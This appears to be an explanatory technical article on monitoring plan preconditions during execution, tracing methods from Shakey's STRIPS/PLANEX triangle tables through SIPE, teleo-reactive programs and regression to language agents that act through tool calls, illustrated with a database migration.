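# Monitoring the preconditions of planned actions, from robots to language agents

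## Actions, preconditions and what a monitor does

Execution monitoring means checking, while an agent carries out a plan, whether the plan can still succeed. A precondition is a fact that must be true for an action to be possible or to have its intended result. For example, a robot can carry a box into the next room only if the door is open, and a program can copy a file only if the file exists. A monitor compares the world with what the plan requires and decides whether the agent should continue. Robotics researchers have worked on such monitors since 1971. Language agents now face the same problem. These are language models that act on software or on the world through tool calls, each made up of a tool's name and its arguments, and read the results.

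### States, actions and plans

In the simplest formal treatment, a state is a set of true facts, and by the usual convention anything not in the set is assumed false. An action changes the state by adding and removing facts.

The classic notation for actions comes from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planning program written for robots around 1970. A University of Texas course page, *Planning*, describes a STRIPS action with three lists: the facts that must be true before the agent can apply it, the facts to delete from the state afterwards, and the facts to add. These lists form an action model, a written description of the action's preconditions and effects. The action is applicable in state *s* when *s* contains every fact on the precondition list, and the next state is (*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts. All other facts stay the same, so the model doesn't have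 to list what the action leaves unchanged.

In the example used throughout, a company asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one and then get rid of the old one. The plan has three steps.

| Step | Action | Needs | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the old database to file F | old database readable | F exists | – |
| 2 | Load F into the new database | F exists; new database exists | records loaded | – |
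| 3 | Delete the old database | records loaded; deletion authorised | old database removed | old database readable |

The goal is a state that contains both "records loaded" and "old database removed". Suppose at the start the old database is readable, the new database exists and somebody has authorised the deletion. Step 1 is then applicable and adds "F exists". That fact and "new database exists" make step 2 applicable. Step 2 adds "records loaded", which step 3 needs. After step 3, the state contains both goal facts.

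*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produce. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. Exporting and then loading, with no third step, is executable but not valid, because the old database is still there. Loading before exporting is not executable.

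If a database is unreadable, the export tool fails and returns an error. But in step 3, the server will delete a database even if nobody has copied its records. "Records loaded" is a precondition only because the company wants to keep its customers' data, and unless someone builds a check for it, the deletion will go through whether or not the records have been loaded. The same may hold for "deletion authorised" if the agent's account has the technical permission to delete.

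### Why a valid plan can fail

A planner can prove that the three steps reach the goal, but the proof holds only for its model, which here consists of the table and the starting facts, so the records may still be lost. Munson (1971), working at the Stanford Research Institute, argued in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* that because software cannot fully model a robot's surroundings, the robot must monitor how well its execution of a plan is going. Before defining a plan or its execution, he distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and the actions that interact with the world from the robot's descriptions of those actions. In the migration, the first distinction separates what is on the disk from the entry "F exists" in the agent's model. The second separates the export program, with its time limits and bugs, from its description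 in the first row of the table.

The model of an action can be wrong. For example, the export tool might write at most a million rows when the company has three million customers. F would exist, the load would finish without an error, and the model would add "records loaded" as the expected effect of loading. Step 3 would then delete the only complete copy. In the survey *Execution Monitoring*, Fritz (2005) traces such modelling errors to the qualification problem, the impossibility of listing every condition an action needs to succeed.

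An action can also fail even when the model is right about what it normally does, for example because the disk fills up halfway through the export. Other people can interfere too. An administrator may delete the new database during the export, mistaking it for junk because it is empty. A second Texas course page, *Plan Monitoring*, gives both reasons for monitoring plans, and counts nature among the other actors. Fritz adds a subtler problem, a change of objective. If the legal department decides that the company must keep the old database for seven years, the plan would still work, but the company would no longer want the result.

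A monitor catches some of these failures more easily than others. The full disk and the missing new database both make facts listed in the table false, so a monitor that checks those facts will find the problem. The row limit also makes "records loaded" false, but a monitor can detect this only by comparing the number of records on both sides. Checking that F exists and that the load returned no error would not reveal it. The monitor therefore needs a check for incomplete exports, either from whoever wrote the table or from another source.

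### The monitoring loop

Fritz divides a monitor's work into parts. We can trace them in the migration, just after the export tool reports that it is done.

The *model* supplies an expectation. According to the table, F should now exist and the three starting facts should still hold.

*Observations* come from the world. They may arrive at regular intervals or in answer to a request, and they typically reveal only part of the state. Here the agent lists the directory and sees that F is there, with a size of zero bytes.

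The next step is *diagnosis*, or state estimation, which uses the model and the history of observations to work out what state the world is in and what sequence of events led there. The difference between what the monitor expected and what it observed is a discrepancy. An empty F could mean that the disk was full, that the old database had no records in it, or that another process overwrote the file. The monitor doesn't always need to determine which. Fritz argues that identifying the exact discrepancy is often unnecessary and can itself require a lot of state estimation, unlike an earlier framework by Bjäreland (2001) that made the exact discrepancy central. The cause can still matter for the repair, since running the export again helps if another process overwrote F but not if the disk is full.

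*State evaluation* is the check of whether the plan still works from the estimated state and, where costs matter, whether it is still the best plan. Almost any discrepancy matters in the small artificial domains of the planning literature, because they include only facts relevant to the problem. In most real domains, many discrepancies are irrelevant, such as a log file that has grown or an unrelated table that a colleague has created.

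If the plan passes the evaluation, the agent continues. Otherwise it *replans*, by repairing the old plan or making a new one. Fritz prefers this word to Bjäreland's "recovery" because some surprises are helpful. For example, a colleague may already have loaded the records, so the agent has nothing to recover from and can skip that step.

Some designs leave out diagnosis. De Giacomo and colleagues (1998), whose framework Fritz reviews, didn't need it because they assumed that the agent observes outside events directly. An agent in a company's systems seldom can. It finds the new database gone and has to guess who removed it and why.

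### Three things to check

The evaluation step can check whether the next action, or the whole remainder of the plan, is feasible. It can also check the goal. In *Planning and acting in the real world*, lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, Lascarides calls the first check action monitoring and the second plan monitoring.

Take the moment before step 2. Checking the next action means confirming that F exists and that the new database exists. Checking the remaining plan means collecting the preconditions of steps 2 and 3 and striking out the ones that a remaining step will supply in time. "Records loaded" drops out, since step 2 supplies it. What is left is that F exists, that the new database exists and that the deletion is authorised. (Triangle tables, the subject of the next section, store these lists for every point in a plan.)

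The extra fact matters if, for example, a manager withdraws the authorisation while the export is running. An agent that checks only the next action goes ahead with the load, perhaps for hours, and discovers the problem only at step 3, when there are two live copies of the customer data. Lascarides's general complaint is that action monitoring "executes everything until actual failure". A check of the remaining plan would stop the agent before the load, when it could still easily ask the manager what to do instead. Such a check can also let the agent take advantage of unexpected circumstances that make the rest of the plan easier.

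A monitor that looks ahead still needs the later check. An authorisation that was valid before step 2 may no longer be valid by step 3, and the deletion is the only migration step that nobody can undo without a backup.

Checking the goal means testing whether "records loaded" and "old database removed" are already true. If both are, the agent should stop, even if steps remain on its list. After the last step, the same check shows whether the agent has reached the goal or only finished the list. Inspecting the databases can't show whether the company still wants the goal, so someone has to ask.

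All of this gets harder when the agent sees only part of the state. The plan then has to include sensing actions, as Lascarides notes, and these can also fail.

### What is different about a language agent

A language model produces text, and a program around it, the harness, turns some of that text into action. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post from April 2026, describes the harness as the loop that calls the model and routes its tool calls to the right infrastructure. Each tool call consists of a name and an input, and returns a string. To delete the old database, the model might write `delete_database(name="customers_old")`, and the harness would pass on the call and return text such as "deleted". If the machine that executes the calls fails, Anthropic's harness catches the failure and returns it to the model as a tool-call error. Such an error can leave it unclear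 how much of the action was completed. If the export returns one, F may be complete, partial or missing.

The parts of Fritz's loop are harder to find in this arrangement, beginning with the plan. Many agents use a design called ReAct, in which the model reasons a little, makes a call, reads the result and reasons again. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses plain ReAct as its baseline, with no explicit plan, so any planning has to emerge from step to step. In a second condition, the model first wrote a plan, which the same loop then received as context, but nothing enforced it. A rule-based checker tested whether the run carried out the declared steps in order, allowing other actions in between. With the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 27% of runs passed on household tasks in a simulator, 25% on repairing software and 68% on the web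 tasks of WebArena. Runs with long plans passed less often. Qwen3.6, another open-weight model, kept to the declared order in 42% of its WebArena runs, but in only about 5% of those where the plan had more than ten steps. Stronger models may well follow their plans more faithfully. But a monitor cannot check the rest of a plan that no one has written down, and a written plan is a poor guide to what needs checking if the agent is not following it.

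The action model is usually missing too. The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for offering tools to language models. In the July 2026 version of its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a title, a description, icons, an input schema, an output schema, and annotations about the tool's behaviour. It has no field for preconditions or effects in the STRIPS sense. The schemas allow a schema check, which tests whether a call names an existing tool and has arguments of the right form. `delete_database(name="customers_old")` passes that test whether or not the records have been loaded. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) describes the same gap in planning terms, noting that a schema specifies how to call a tool but not what state the tool requires or produces.

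Some tool descriptions state preconditions in prose. For a tool that creates a shopping basket, the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the description mention when baskets expire, so that the model can take this into account. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses the toy domain of stacking blocks, goes further. Its descriptions of the four block-moving tools list each tool's preconditions and effects on the state. This amounts to an action model written in prose, though for a very small and closed domain. The model still has to trust the descriptions. As *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out, it chooses tools from the name, schema and description alone and cannot inspect the code. Munson's second distinction is sharper here, because the person who wrote the description and the person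 who relies on it may work for different companies.

A robot's camera can keep delivering images while the robot does something else, but a language agent mostly learns about the world by making calls. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built their test environment around this fact. An *epistemic* call returns an observation without changing the state, while an *ontic* call changes the state and returns only an acknowledgement. An epistemic call that reads the current state is a state query, and unless the agent makes one, it has only its own expectation of what the last action did. Real tools often return more than an acknowledgement. Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool can report a broken business rule, such as the specification's example of a travel date in the past, and the model can then correct the call. Such an error helps when the tool's programmer foresaw the condition and the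 tool refuses to act, but a deletion that succeeds returns no such error.

Between calls, the agent relies mainly on its record of past actions and their reported results. Anthropic keeps this record in an append-only log, stored separately from the model's context. In a long task the harness may replace earlier parts of the context with a summary, and Anthropic warns in its post that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. Even a complete log contains only what the tools reported at the time. An hour after the export, the log would still show that the agent wrote F successfully, even if someone had since deleted F.

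## Triangle tables and the rule for executing them

A triangle table shows, for each fact that a step in a plan needs, whether an earlier step or the starting situation supplies it. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute devised it for Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a push bar, which moved boxes between rooms and was controlled by a computer over a radio link. One program, STRIPS, planned Shakey's tasks, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described the first version of PLANEX and its table. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, extended both and credited Munson with prompting them to try a table.

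PLANEX reused as much of the old plan as it could. It skipped steps that had become unnecessary, repeated steps that had failed, and called the planner again only when no part of the plan fitted the situation. Replanning after every step would have avoided many execution problems, but Fikes and colleagues thought it was too slow. In one of their experiments, STRIPS took more than twelve minutes to find a seven-step plan. A language agent can choose its next call in seconds, so it has less reason to avoid replanning, but it can still use the table as a list of what should be true before each step.

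### Filling in a table

For a plan of *n* steps, the table has *n* + 1 rows and *n* + 1 columns, with the columns numbered from 0. Each step has a row, and the last row is for the goal. Column 0 holds facts from the starting situation, and each of the other columns holds the facts that one step adds.

In the column for step 2, the top cell, in row 3, holds everything on the step's add list. The cell below it holds what is left of that list after step 3 has made its deletions, and so on down to the last row, which shows what will still be true when the plan ends. In each row we mark the facts that the row's step needs, or in the last row the facts that the goal requires. If a step needs a fact that no earlier step has added, the fact has to come from the starting situation, so we write it in column 0 of that step's row and mark it there.

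In an example from the 1972 paper, Shakey is in room R1 and has to fetch a box from room R2. The plan is to go through the door into R2 and push the box back through the door to R1. The first step adds "robot in R2". This fact is marked in the row for the push, because the robot must be in the same room as the box to push it. It is missing from the last row, because pushing the box takes the robot back to R1. The last row contains "robot in R1" and "box in R1", but only the box's location is marked, because the task didn't specify where the robot should end up.

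The table for the database migration looks like this, with asterisks for marks.

| Row | Column 0: starting situation | Column 1: added by export | Column 2: added by load | Column 3: added by deletion | Row belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old database readable* | | | | Step 1: export to F |
| 2 | new database exists* | F exists* | | | Step 2: load F |
| 3 | deletion authorised* | F exists | records loaded* | | Step 3: delete old database |
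| 4 | – | F exists | records loaded* | old database removed* | Goal |

"F exists" stays in its column down to the last row because no step deletes the file, but it is marked only in row 2 because only the load step uses it. PLANEX ignores unmarked facts. STRIPS kept them because it reused sequences of steps from old plans in new ones, which required a record of everything each sequence would add.

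### Kernels

The *i*-th kernel is the rectangle of cells in rows *i* to *n* + 1 and columns 0 to *i* − 1. A kernel is true when all the marked facts inside it are true. If the *i*-th kernel is true, the steps from *i* onwards can all run and will reach the goal, provided the actions have the effects in their descriptions.

Kernel 2 of the migration, which covers rows 2 to 4 and columns 0 and 1, shows why. Its marked facts are that the new database exists, that the deletion is authorised and that F exists. If these hold, the load can run. The load adds "records loaded", which lies just outside the kernel. Everything marked in row 3 is then true, so the deletion can run too. In general, each marked fact in the remaining rows is either inside the kernel, and so already true, or in the column of a step that has yet to run and will add it.

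Fikes computed the kernels backwards, without drawing rectangles. The last kernel, *K*ₙ₊₁, consists of the facts that the goal needs. For every earlier step,

*Kᵢ* = (*Kᵢ*₊₁ − facts that step *i* adds) ∪ facts that step *i* needs.

This is an early case of regression, working backwards from a goal through an action to find what must hold before it. In the migration, *K*₄ is "records loaded" and "old database removed". The deletion makes the second condition true, so we replace it with what the deletion needs, which gives *K*₃. Repeating this step twice more completes the list.

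| Kernel | Facts that must all be true | What to do if this is the highest true kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | records loaded; old database removed | Stop |
| 3 | records loaded; deletion authorised | Delete the old database |
| 2 | F exists; new database exists; deletion authorised | Load F into the new database |
| 1 | old database readable; new database exists; deletion authorised | Export the old database to F |

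Only the last step needs "Deletion authorised", but the condition is in kernels 1, 2 and 3, so a monitor that tests the kernels would detect before the load that authorisation had been withdrawn.

### The PLANEX rule

Before each action, PLANEX tests the kernels from the highest number down. If the highest-numbered kernel is true, the goal holds and the robot stops. Otherwise PLANEX takes the highest kernel that is true, executes the one step that belongs to it, and tests again. If no kernel is true, it calls STRIPS. The 1971 version gives STRIPS each kernel as a separate goal, because one or two extra steps are often enough to return the robot to some point in the original plan.

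PLANEX first checks whether the work is already finished, then whether it is nearly finished, and goes back to the first step only if no later step will work. Fikes and colleagues call this "a rather optimistic bias". When everything goes well, PLANEX executes the steps in their original order.

Each test could be slow, because PLANEX used a theorem prover to derive the facts from Shakey's model of the world. Kernels overlap, so PLANEX went through the table cell by cell, roughly from left to right and from the bottom up, and never tested a cell twice in one scan. Suppose the export has just finished. PLANEX would first test "records loaded", which is false. That fact is in kernels 3 and 4, so this one test rules out both. PLANEX would then test the three facts in kernel 2, find them true and start the load, after a total of four tests. A language agent might need a separate tool call for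 each test, so the same method would save it calls. Fikes and colleagues conjectured, without proof, that no other scan that always finds the highest true kernel tests fewer cells on average.

### Shakey at work

Fikes traced an imagined run in which Shakey has to push three boxes together and its model is wrong in three places. Box 1 is already next to box 2, though the model places it elsewhere. A box missing from the model is in the way, and a door that the model lists as open is closed. The six-step plan begins with going to box 1 and pushing it to box 2.

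On its way to box 1, the robot bumps into the unknown box. The routine for going to an object backs the robot off, takes a picture and adds the obstacle to the model. The highest true kernel is the same as before, so PLANEX repeats the step with a route around the obstacle. The robot arrives and touches nothing. It takes another picture and corrects the location of box 1, and PLANEX can now prove that the two boxes are together. PLANEX skips the push and sends the robot to the next room for box 3. There the robot finds the door closed, and no kernel is true. STRIPS produces a five-step detour through a third room, which makes the kernel before the final push true, and PLANEX returns to the old table and finishes the job.

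This run needed a new plan for the closed door, but later versions of PLANEX could sometimes avoid replanning. STRIPS began to generalise its plans by replacing the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes with parameters wherever the plan would still work. When PLANEX received a task, it filled in the parameters that the goal fixed and left the others open. A kernel then counted as true if some choice of values for the open parameters made all its marked facts true, as long as each parameter had the same value throughout the table.

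In *Research and Applications—Artificial Intelligence*, their report to NASA for the year to October 1971, Raphael, Duda and colleagues planned an experiment to show this. Shakey had to use a certain box to block a certain door. The general plan was to go to a door, pass through it, go to another door, pass through that, and block the target door. Halfway along, in a room whose contents Shakey did not know, the researchers would put a box in front of the next door. The camera would detect the box and the model would list that door as blocked, so the original route would no longer work. But the first kernel would be true again with Shakey's current room as the starting room and the computer room as the room in between. Shakey would take that route without help from STRIPS. In 1972 Fikes and colleagues reported an actual run of this kind, in which the robot found a box blocking its way into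 a third room and reached that room through a fourth.

Rebinding is safe only if the goal specifies everything that matters. If the name of the new database were an open parameter and an administrator had deleted the database that the company meant to use, PLANEX could load the customer records into any other existing database, including one with a different purpose.

### Three runs of the migration

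Suppose first that the export has worked but the connection drops at the start of the load, and no records arrive. "Records loaded" is false, so kernels 3 and 4 are false. Kernel 2 is true because F, the new database and the authorisation are all still there. The agent therefore loads F again, without anyone having had to write an instruction for failed loads.

The repetition is harmless here because the failed load inserted no records. If it had stopped after a million records, a second attempt might insert them twice. The table can't show this because the action model has no fact about what is in the new database before the load. If we make "new database empty" a precondition of step 2, it becomes part of kernels 1 and 2. A half-finished load then makes both kernels false, and the planner has to make a kernel true again, presumably by emptying the new database.

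In another run, a colleague had loaded the records the night before and told nobody. Kernel 4 is false because the old database is still there, but kernel 3 is true. The agent therefore skips the export and the load, which saves hours of copying, and goes directly to the deletion. In the same way, Shakey left out the push when box 1 turned out to be next to box 2.

Now suppose that, before the load, somebody deletes the old database and a clean-up job removes F. Half of the goal is true because the old database is gone, but the records are in neither database nor in F, and every kernel is false. The agent has to replan. If its action model includes restoring a backup, the planner can use that action to make kernel 1 true again. Otherwise, no plan exists, and the agent can only report the loss. If F had survived, kernel 2 would have been true. The agent would have loaded F and then stopped,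 because kernel 4 would have been true without it deleting anything.

### The test load

The rule that saved hours in the second run can also make the agent delete data it should keep. Suppose an engineer once copied a thousand customers into the new database as a test and never removed them. The monitor tests "records loaded" by checking whether the customer table in the new database has any rows. It does, and the deletion is authorised, so kernel 3 is true before the agent has done anything. The agent's first action is therefore to delete the only complete copy of three million customer records.

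An agent with no monitor would have run the three steps in order, so it would have exported and loaded the data first. The monitor makes things worse because it tests from the end of the plan, and because a kernel contains facts without any condition on where they came from. PLANEX needs that second property to benefit from other people's work. Fikes and colleagues imagine a robot that has to push a box under a window so that it can climb up and close the window. It finds another box already there and carries on. This works because the robot can stand on almost any box, but a thousand customer records can't replace three million.

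The fact in kernel 3 has to be stricter. If "records loaded" means that every record in the old database is also in the new one, kernel 3 is false after the test load. Kernel 2 is also false, because there is no F yet, so the agent starts with the export, as it should. Adding preconditions to the earlier steps would not help. We could require the new database to be empty before the load, as in the first run, but kernel 3 doesn't contain that fact, so the rule would still skip the load and its preconditions.

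The stricter fact takes more work to test. Comparing the number of records in the old and new databases would catch the thousand rows, but it might miss a test load of the whole database from last month if about as many customers have left since then as have joined. Kernel 4 still requires "records loaded" after the old database is deleted, so the agent would have to save a count or a checksum beforehand to compare against.

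The agent could also be less optimistic and delete only if its own load in this run supplied the records. It would then sometimes repeat a colleague's work, but that seems a minor drawback when nobody can undo the deletion.

### Repetition, order and observation

The rule can get stuck even when the kernels contain the right facts. Suppose the new database always rejects the file because of a date format that the action model doesn't mention. The load fails, kernel 2 stays true, and the agent keeps retrying until someone stops it, because the rule doesn't count attempts. A failed load may add nothing to the model, so the next attempt may be identical. When Shakey repeated its walk to box 1, the second attempt differed from the first because the bump had added an obstacle to the model.

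Fikes and colleagues recognised the underlying problem, an action that keeps failing to produce an effect on its add list. Their proposed remedies were to remove the effect from the list, add preconditions that guarantee it, or repair the action itself, but they had no algorithm for any of these. Limiting the number of attempts would end the loop, but it would not help the agent find what is wrong with its model.

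The table also commits the plan to one order. In *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, another 1972 paper, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson noted that research had centred on linear sequences of actions by a single robot, with a single goal, in a static environment. Suppose the company keeps customers and orders in two old databases, and the plan is to export the customers, export the orders and then load both files. A colleague has already exported the orders and shut down the orders database. Exporting the customers and loading both files would finish the job. But kernel 1 requires both databases to be readable, kernel 2 requires the customer file and a readable orders database, and kernel 3 requires both files. All three are false, so the agent replans unnecessarily. If the plan had listed the two exports in the opposite order, kernel 2 would have been true. A false kernel therefore doesn't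 prove that the remaining steps are useless. Replanning unnecessarily does little harm when planning takes seconds.

A more serious difficulty is that PLANEX tests its kernels against the robot's model. Bundy points out in his lecture slides, *Further Issues in Planning*, that the monitor must keep observing the environment to update that model. In Fikes's run, Shakey discovered all three errors in its model by acting on them. It bumped into one box, failed to touch another, and drove up to a closed door. Each error delayed the robot by only a few minutes. But an agent that deletes a database before discovering that the records were not in the new one learns of its error too late to prevent the loss.

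Shakey had a better way of keeping track of its own position. Raphael and colleagues explain that the model contained an estimate of the error in the robot's location, which the software increased after every movement. When the estimate passed a set tolerance, Shakey took a picture of a landmark such as a doorjamb and corrected its position. A language agent's record normally has no such estimate, so nothing prompts the agent to recheck an old entry. The agent's tools also cannot check some facts. Unless the company records its approvals somewhere the agent can read, no state query will show whether the deletion is still authorised.

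### From tables to programs

The kernel list of the migration can be read as a small program that goes down the list from kernel 4 and carries out the instruction beside the first true entry. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed developing the tables into a general language for programming robots, in which actions would run concurrently, without waiting for one another, instead of being restricted to one step at a time.

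Nilsson took the idea further in the 1990s. *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* describes programs that consist of an ordered list of conditions, each with an action, where each condition corresponds to a kernel. A human programmer can write the list by working backwards from the goal. The list can also branch into a tree when there are several ways to reach a condition. In the migration, for instance, one branch might load the records from F and another might copy them directly between the databases. A triangle table is the special case of a tree with a single path.

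Teleo-reactive programs differ from PLANEX mainly in when they test conditions. PLANEX tests its kernels between actions, whereas a teleo-reactive program evaluates all its conditions continuously and runs an action only as long as its condition is the first true one. If the manager withdrew the authorisation an hour into the load, PLANEX would not detect this until the load ended. Nilsson's program would stop the load at once, which is better if the company has changed its mind and worse if a half-filled database causes trouble. Nilsson accepted that most of this testing is wasted, since at any moment most conditions are irrelevant or easy to predict. He thought the extra computing was worthwhile for the middle level of robot control and possibly for software agents. He also said a program would succeed only if the environment did not frustrate its actions too often.

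Such a program does not stop when it reaches its goal. Nilsson's simulated robots built structures out of bars, stayed idle while a structure was complete, and went back to work whenever it no longer was. The migration program would do likewise if the company left it running. Suppose an auditor restores the old database from a backup a month later to look something up. Kernel 4 becomes false, but kernel 3 is true because the records are loaded and nobody has cancelled the authorisation, so the program deletes the database again.

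## Telling a harmless surprise from one that breaks the plan

Most changes around an agent during a long task don't affect its plan, and whether a change matters can depend on when it happens. If the agent's permission to read the old database is revoked before the export, the migration can't go ahead. The plan still works if this happens once file F is complete, because neither the load nor the deletion reads the old database. The kernels already reflect this difference, since "old database readable" is in kernel 1 but not in kernel 2.

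Even an agent that can replan in seconds has a reason not to do so after every surprise, because the new plan may leave out a step. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared language models' plans for web tasks with human ones. When the models replanned in PDDL, a standard planning language, the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. The agents still completed more of their subgoals with the new plans, so replanning was worthwhile there. In a data migration, though, the missing step could be the one that loads the data.

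### Working backwards through an action

Regression finds the facts that matter. For simple actions, it is the rule Fikes used to compute the kernels, which takes the facts that must be true after an action, removes the ones the action adds, and includes the ones it needs. If the action deletes any of the facts that must be true afterwards, the regression is undefined, because no earlier situation could leave all of them true straight after the action.

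The migration meets this condition, but it would not if the steps were ordered delete, export, load. Working backwards through the load and the export leaves "old database readable" in the set. The deletion makes that fact false, so the regression is undefined and no starting situation could make this order work.

Fritz describes a kernel as "exactly the regression of the goal" through the remaining steps, and says Fikes and colleagues either didn't realise this in 1972 or didn't point it out. They got their kernels as a by-product, because STRIPS planned backwards from the goal. If we define kernels by regression, we can compute them for a plan from any source, as long as we have a model of its actions.

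The definition also extends to actions that STRIPS cannot describe. Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, define the regression of a condition through an action as what must hold before the action exactly when the condition holds after it. For example, if a load tool silently skips customers without an email address, "records loaded" will be true after the load only if every record in F has an address. Regression puts that requirement into kernel 2, so the agent can check F before it spends hours loading. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (2026) extends regression to domains in which rules derive some facts from others, and uses execution monitoring to compare approximate methods by how many states each can handle.

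### What each step is for

A kernel lists facts without saying why the plan needs them. SIPE, a planner that Wilkins and others built at the Stanford Research Institute in the 1980s, also stored the reasons. *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1985) describes how each goal in a SIPE plan is linked to the later step that depends on it and has to stay true until that step has run. In the migration, "F exists" would be linked to the load. "Records loaded" would be marked as the plan's main purpose, so it would have to stay true until the end.

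SIPE also records the assumptions behind a choice of method. In Wilkins's example, John plans to take a taxi to the airport because his car is broken. SIPE does not add steps to make such an assumption true, such as breaking the car. But if, before the taxi steps begin, SIPE receives information that the car works, it removes all of those steps and replans the journey.

A working car would not stop the taxi from reaching the airport, so the old plan could still succeed, but the reason for choosing it would be gone. Something similar could happen in the migration if the agent had chosen to go through F only because a firewall blocked direct copying between the databases. If the network team opened the firewall, no fact in the kernels would change, so PLANEX would carry on with the export, while SIPE would reconsider the plan.

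When a report of something unexpected arrives, SIPE inserts an imaginary "Mother Nature" action into the plan after the current step. Its effects are the reported changes and anything that follows from them. SIPE then searches the plan for six kinds of problem:

- the step just taken has not achieved its purpose
- a fact that was already true, and that SIPE has to preserve for a later step, has become false
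- a fact that SIPE expected to find true later in the plan will be false by then
- an assumption behind a later part of the plan no longer holds
- the next step uses something unknown, such as an object whose location nobody knows
- one of several parallel branches has lost its result by the time they join.

If SIPE finds none of these, it treats the surprise as harmless. It also looks for helpful changes, such as a later step whose main effect is already true, and removes the steps leading up to that effect if this causes no new problem.

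Wilkins could claim that nothing else can go wrong with a SIPE plan because he assumed that an action works whenever its conditions hold. He also assumed that SIPE receives reports as correct logical statements, and that nothing has gone wrong beyond what they state or imply. He knew this left out the hard problem of turning camera images into such statements. For a language agent, the output of a database query is much easier to translate than a camera image, but it is no safer than it was for robots to assume that an action works whenever its listed conditions hold.

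### Watching a fact from supply to use

Links between steps also show when a fact needs watching. Reece and Tate (1994), in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure*, generated monitors from these links automatically. For each dependency in the plan, their planner sends the executing agent a record naming a fact, the step that needs it and the step or steps that can supply it. The agent turns each record into a monitor that becomes active once the fact should be true and expires after the step that needs it. For the migration, the monitors would cover these periods.

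| Fact | Watch from | Watch until |
|---|---|---|
| old database readable | start | export |
| new database exists | start | load |
| deletion authorised | start | deletion |
| F exists | export | load |
| records loaded | load | end of plan |
| old database removed | deletion | end of plan |

Between steps, a monitor watches the facts in the kernel for the next step, but the timing of the check is different. Reece and Tate addressed plans in which days may pass between the step that supplies a fact and the step that uses it. If the company runs both databases side by side for a week before the deletion, and somebody damages the new one on Tuesday, a check just before the deletion would find the damage the following Monday. A monitor could report the damage on Tuesday, when there is still time to reload the records.

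The agent can then try to restore the fact, ask the planner to repair the plan, or give up the task if too little time remains for a repair. Restoring the fact may be risky, because the extra action can change other facts that the plan relies on.

Reece and Tate's monitors can also protect facts for steps that the agent does not yet have permission to take. A planner with authority for only the opening steps of a plan can still have the agent guard their results for later. This would suit a company that lets its agent export and load the records while managers decide whether to allow the deletion.

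The monitors respond only when new information enters the agent's model of the world. They do not gather that information themselves, and Reece and Tate concede that their approach is only as good as the agent's sensing. A language agent could monitor "records loaded" all week and learn nothing unless the agent or its harness kept querying the database, and each query would use some resources.

### Simulating the rest of the plan

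A monitor can also work forwards from the situation it has found, instead of backwards from the goal. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998), in *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, did this for programs with loops and choices, whereas PLANEX could monitor only fixed sequences of steps. After each step, their monitor checks whether an outside event has occurred. If so, it adds a test of the goal to the end of the program and simulates the remaining steps from the new situation. It treats the event as a problem only if the simulation can no longer finish.

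Their simulated robot has to stack lettered blocks into a tower that spells "paris" or "rome". No block has the letter P, so the robot starts building "rome". Another agent then puts blocks on top of one M and one O. Enough other letters are free, so the simulation succeeds and the robot carries on. Next, the other agent covers every remaining O. The simulation fails, and the monitor searches for the shortest series of extra actions that would let the program finish. Moving an R off one of the Os is enough. When the other agent later piles three blocks on the O that the robot needs, the monitor adds three actions to clear them.

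Fritz compares the time and memory that the two directions need. Regression can be done before execution, so the agent only has to compare facts later, but storing the results takes memory. Simulation needs no stored conditions, but the agent has to wait for it after each surprise.

De Giacomo and colleagues point out a weakness in their own test. It checks whether the rest of the program can run, even if there is nothing left to do. Suppose that, after the export, a colleague loads the records and deletes both the old database and F. The goal is true, so PLANEX would stop. But the remaining program begins by loading F, which no longer exists, so the simulation fails. If the agent can restore backups, the monitor might bring back the old database and export it again so that the agent could load the records and delete the database a second time.

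Simulation is also difficult when the plan includes looking things up. A program that reads a table and then decides what to do can't be simulated in advance, because what it will read is not yet known. De Giacomo and colleagues suggest checking that the program finishes for every possible result. This may be feasible for a yes-or-no question, but hardly for the contents of a customer database.

### Plans without a fixed order

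A false kernel can be a false alarm if the plan fixes an order that the task does not require, as in the earlier example where a colleague had already exported the orders and shut down the orders database. A partially ordered plan would require only that both exports come before the load. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, call such a plan viable if the remaining steps, in at least one permitted order, would reach the goal from the current situation. They check this by regressing the goal along all the permitted orders, sharing the work where the orders overlap. In the example, regressing the goal through the load gives "customer file exists" and "orders file exists". Either export could come just before the load, so the method regresses this set through each. Regressing it through the customer export gives "orders file exists"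 and "customer database readable". Both are true, so the agent exports the customers and then loads both files.

Muise and colleagues compared this with monitoring a single order on problems from five domains of the International Planning Competition. Their method could continue in up to 2.5 times as many states, though on some problems the number was the same. These counts are only a rough guide because they include states that could never occur. The competition problems also leave little freedom in how actions are ordered. The researchers designed an artificial domain with more freedom and ran 1,000 trials in it, making a random fact false at every time step. The partially ordered plan always reached the goal, while the success rate of the single order fell towards zero as plans grew longer. That single order was the one their planner happened to produce, and one other order would have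 succeeded every time.

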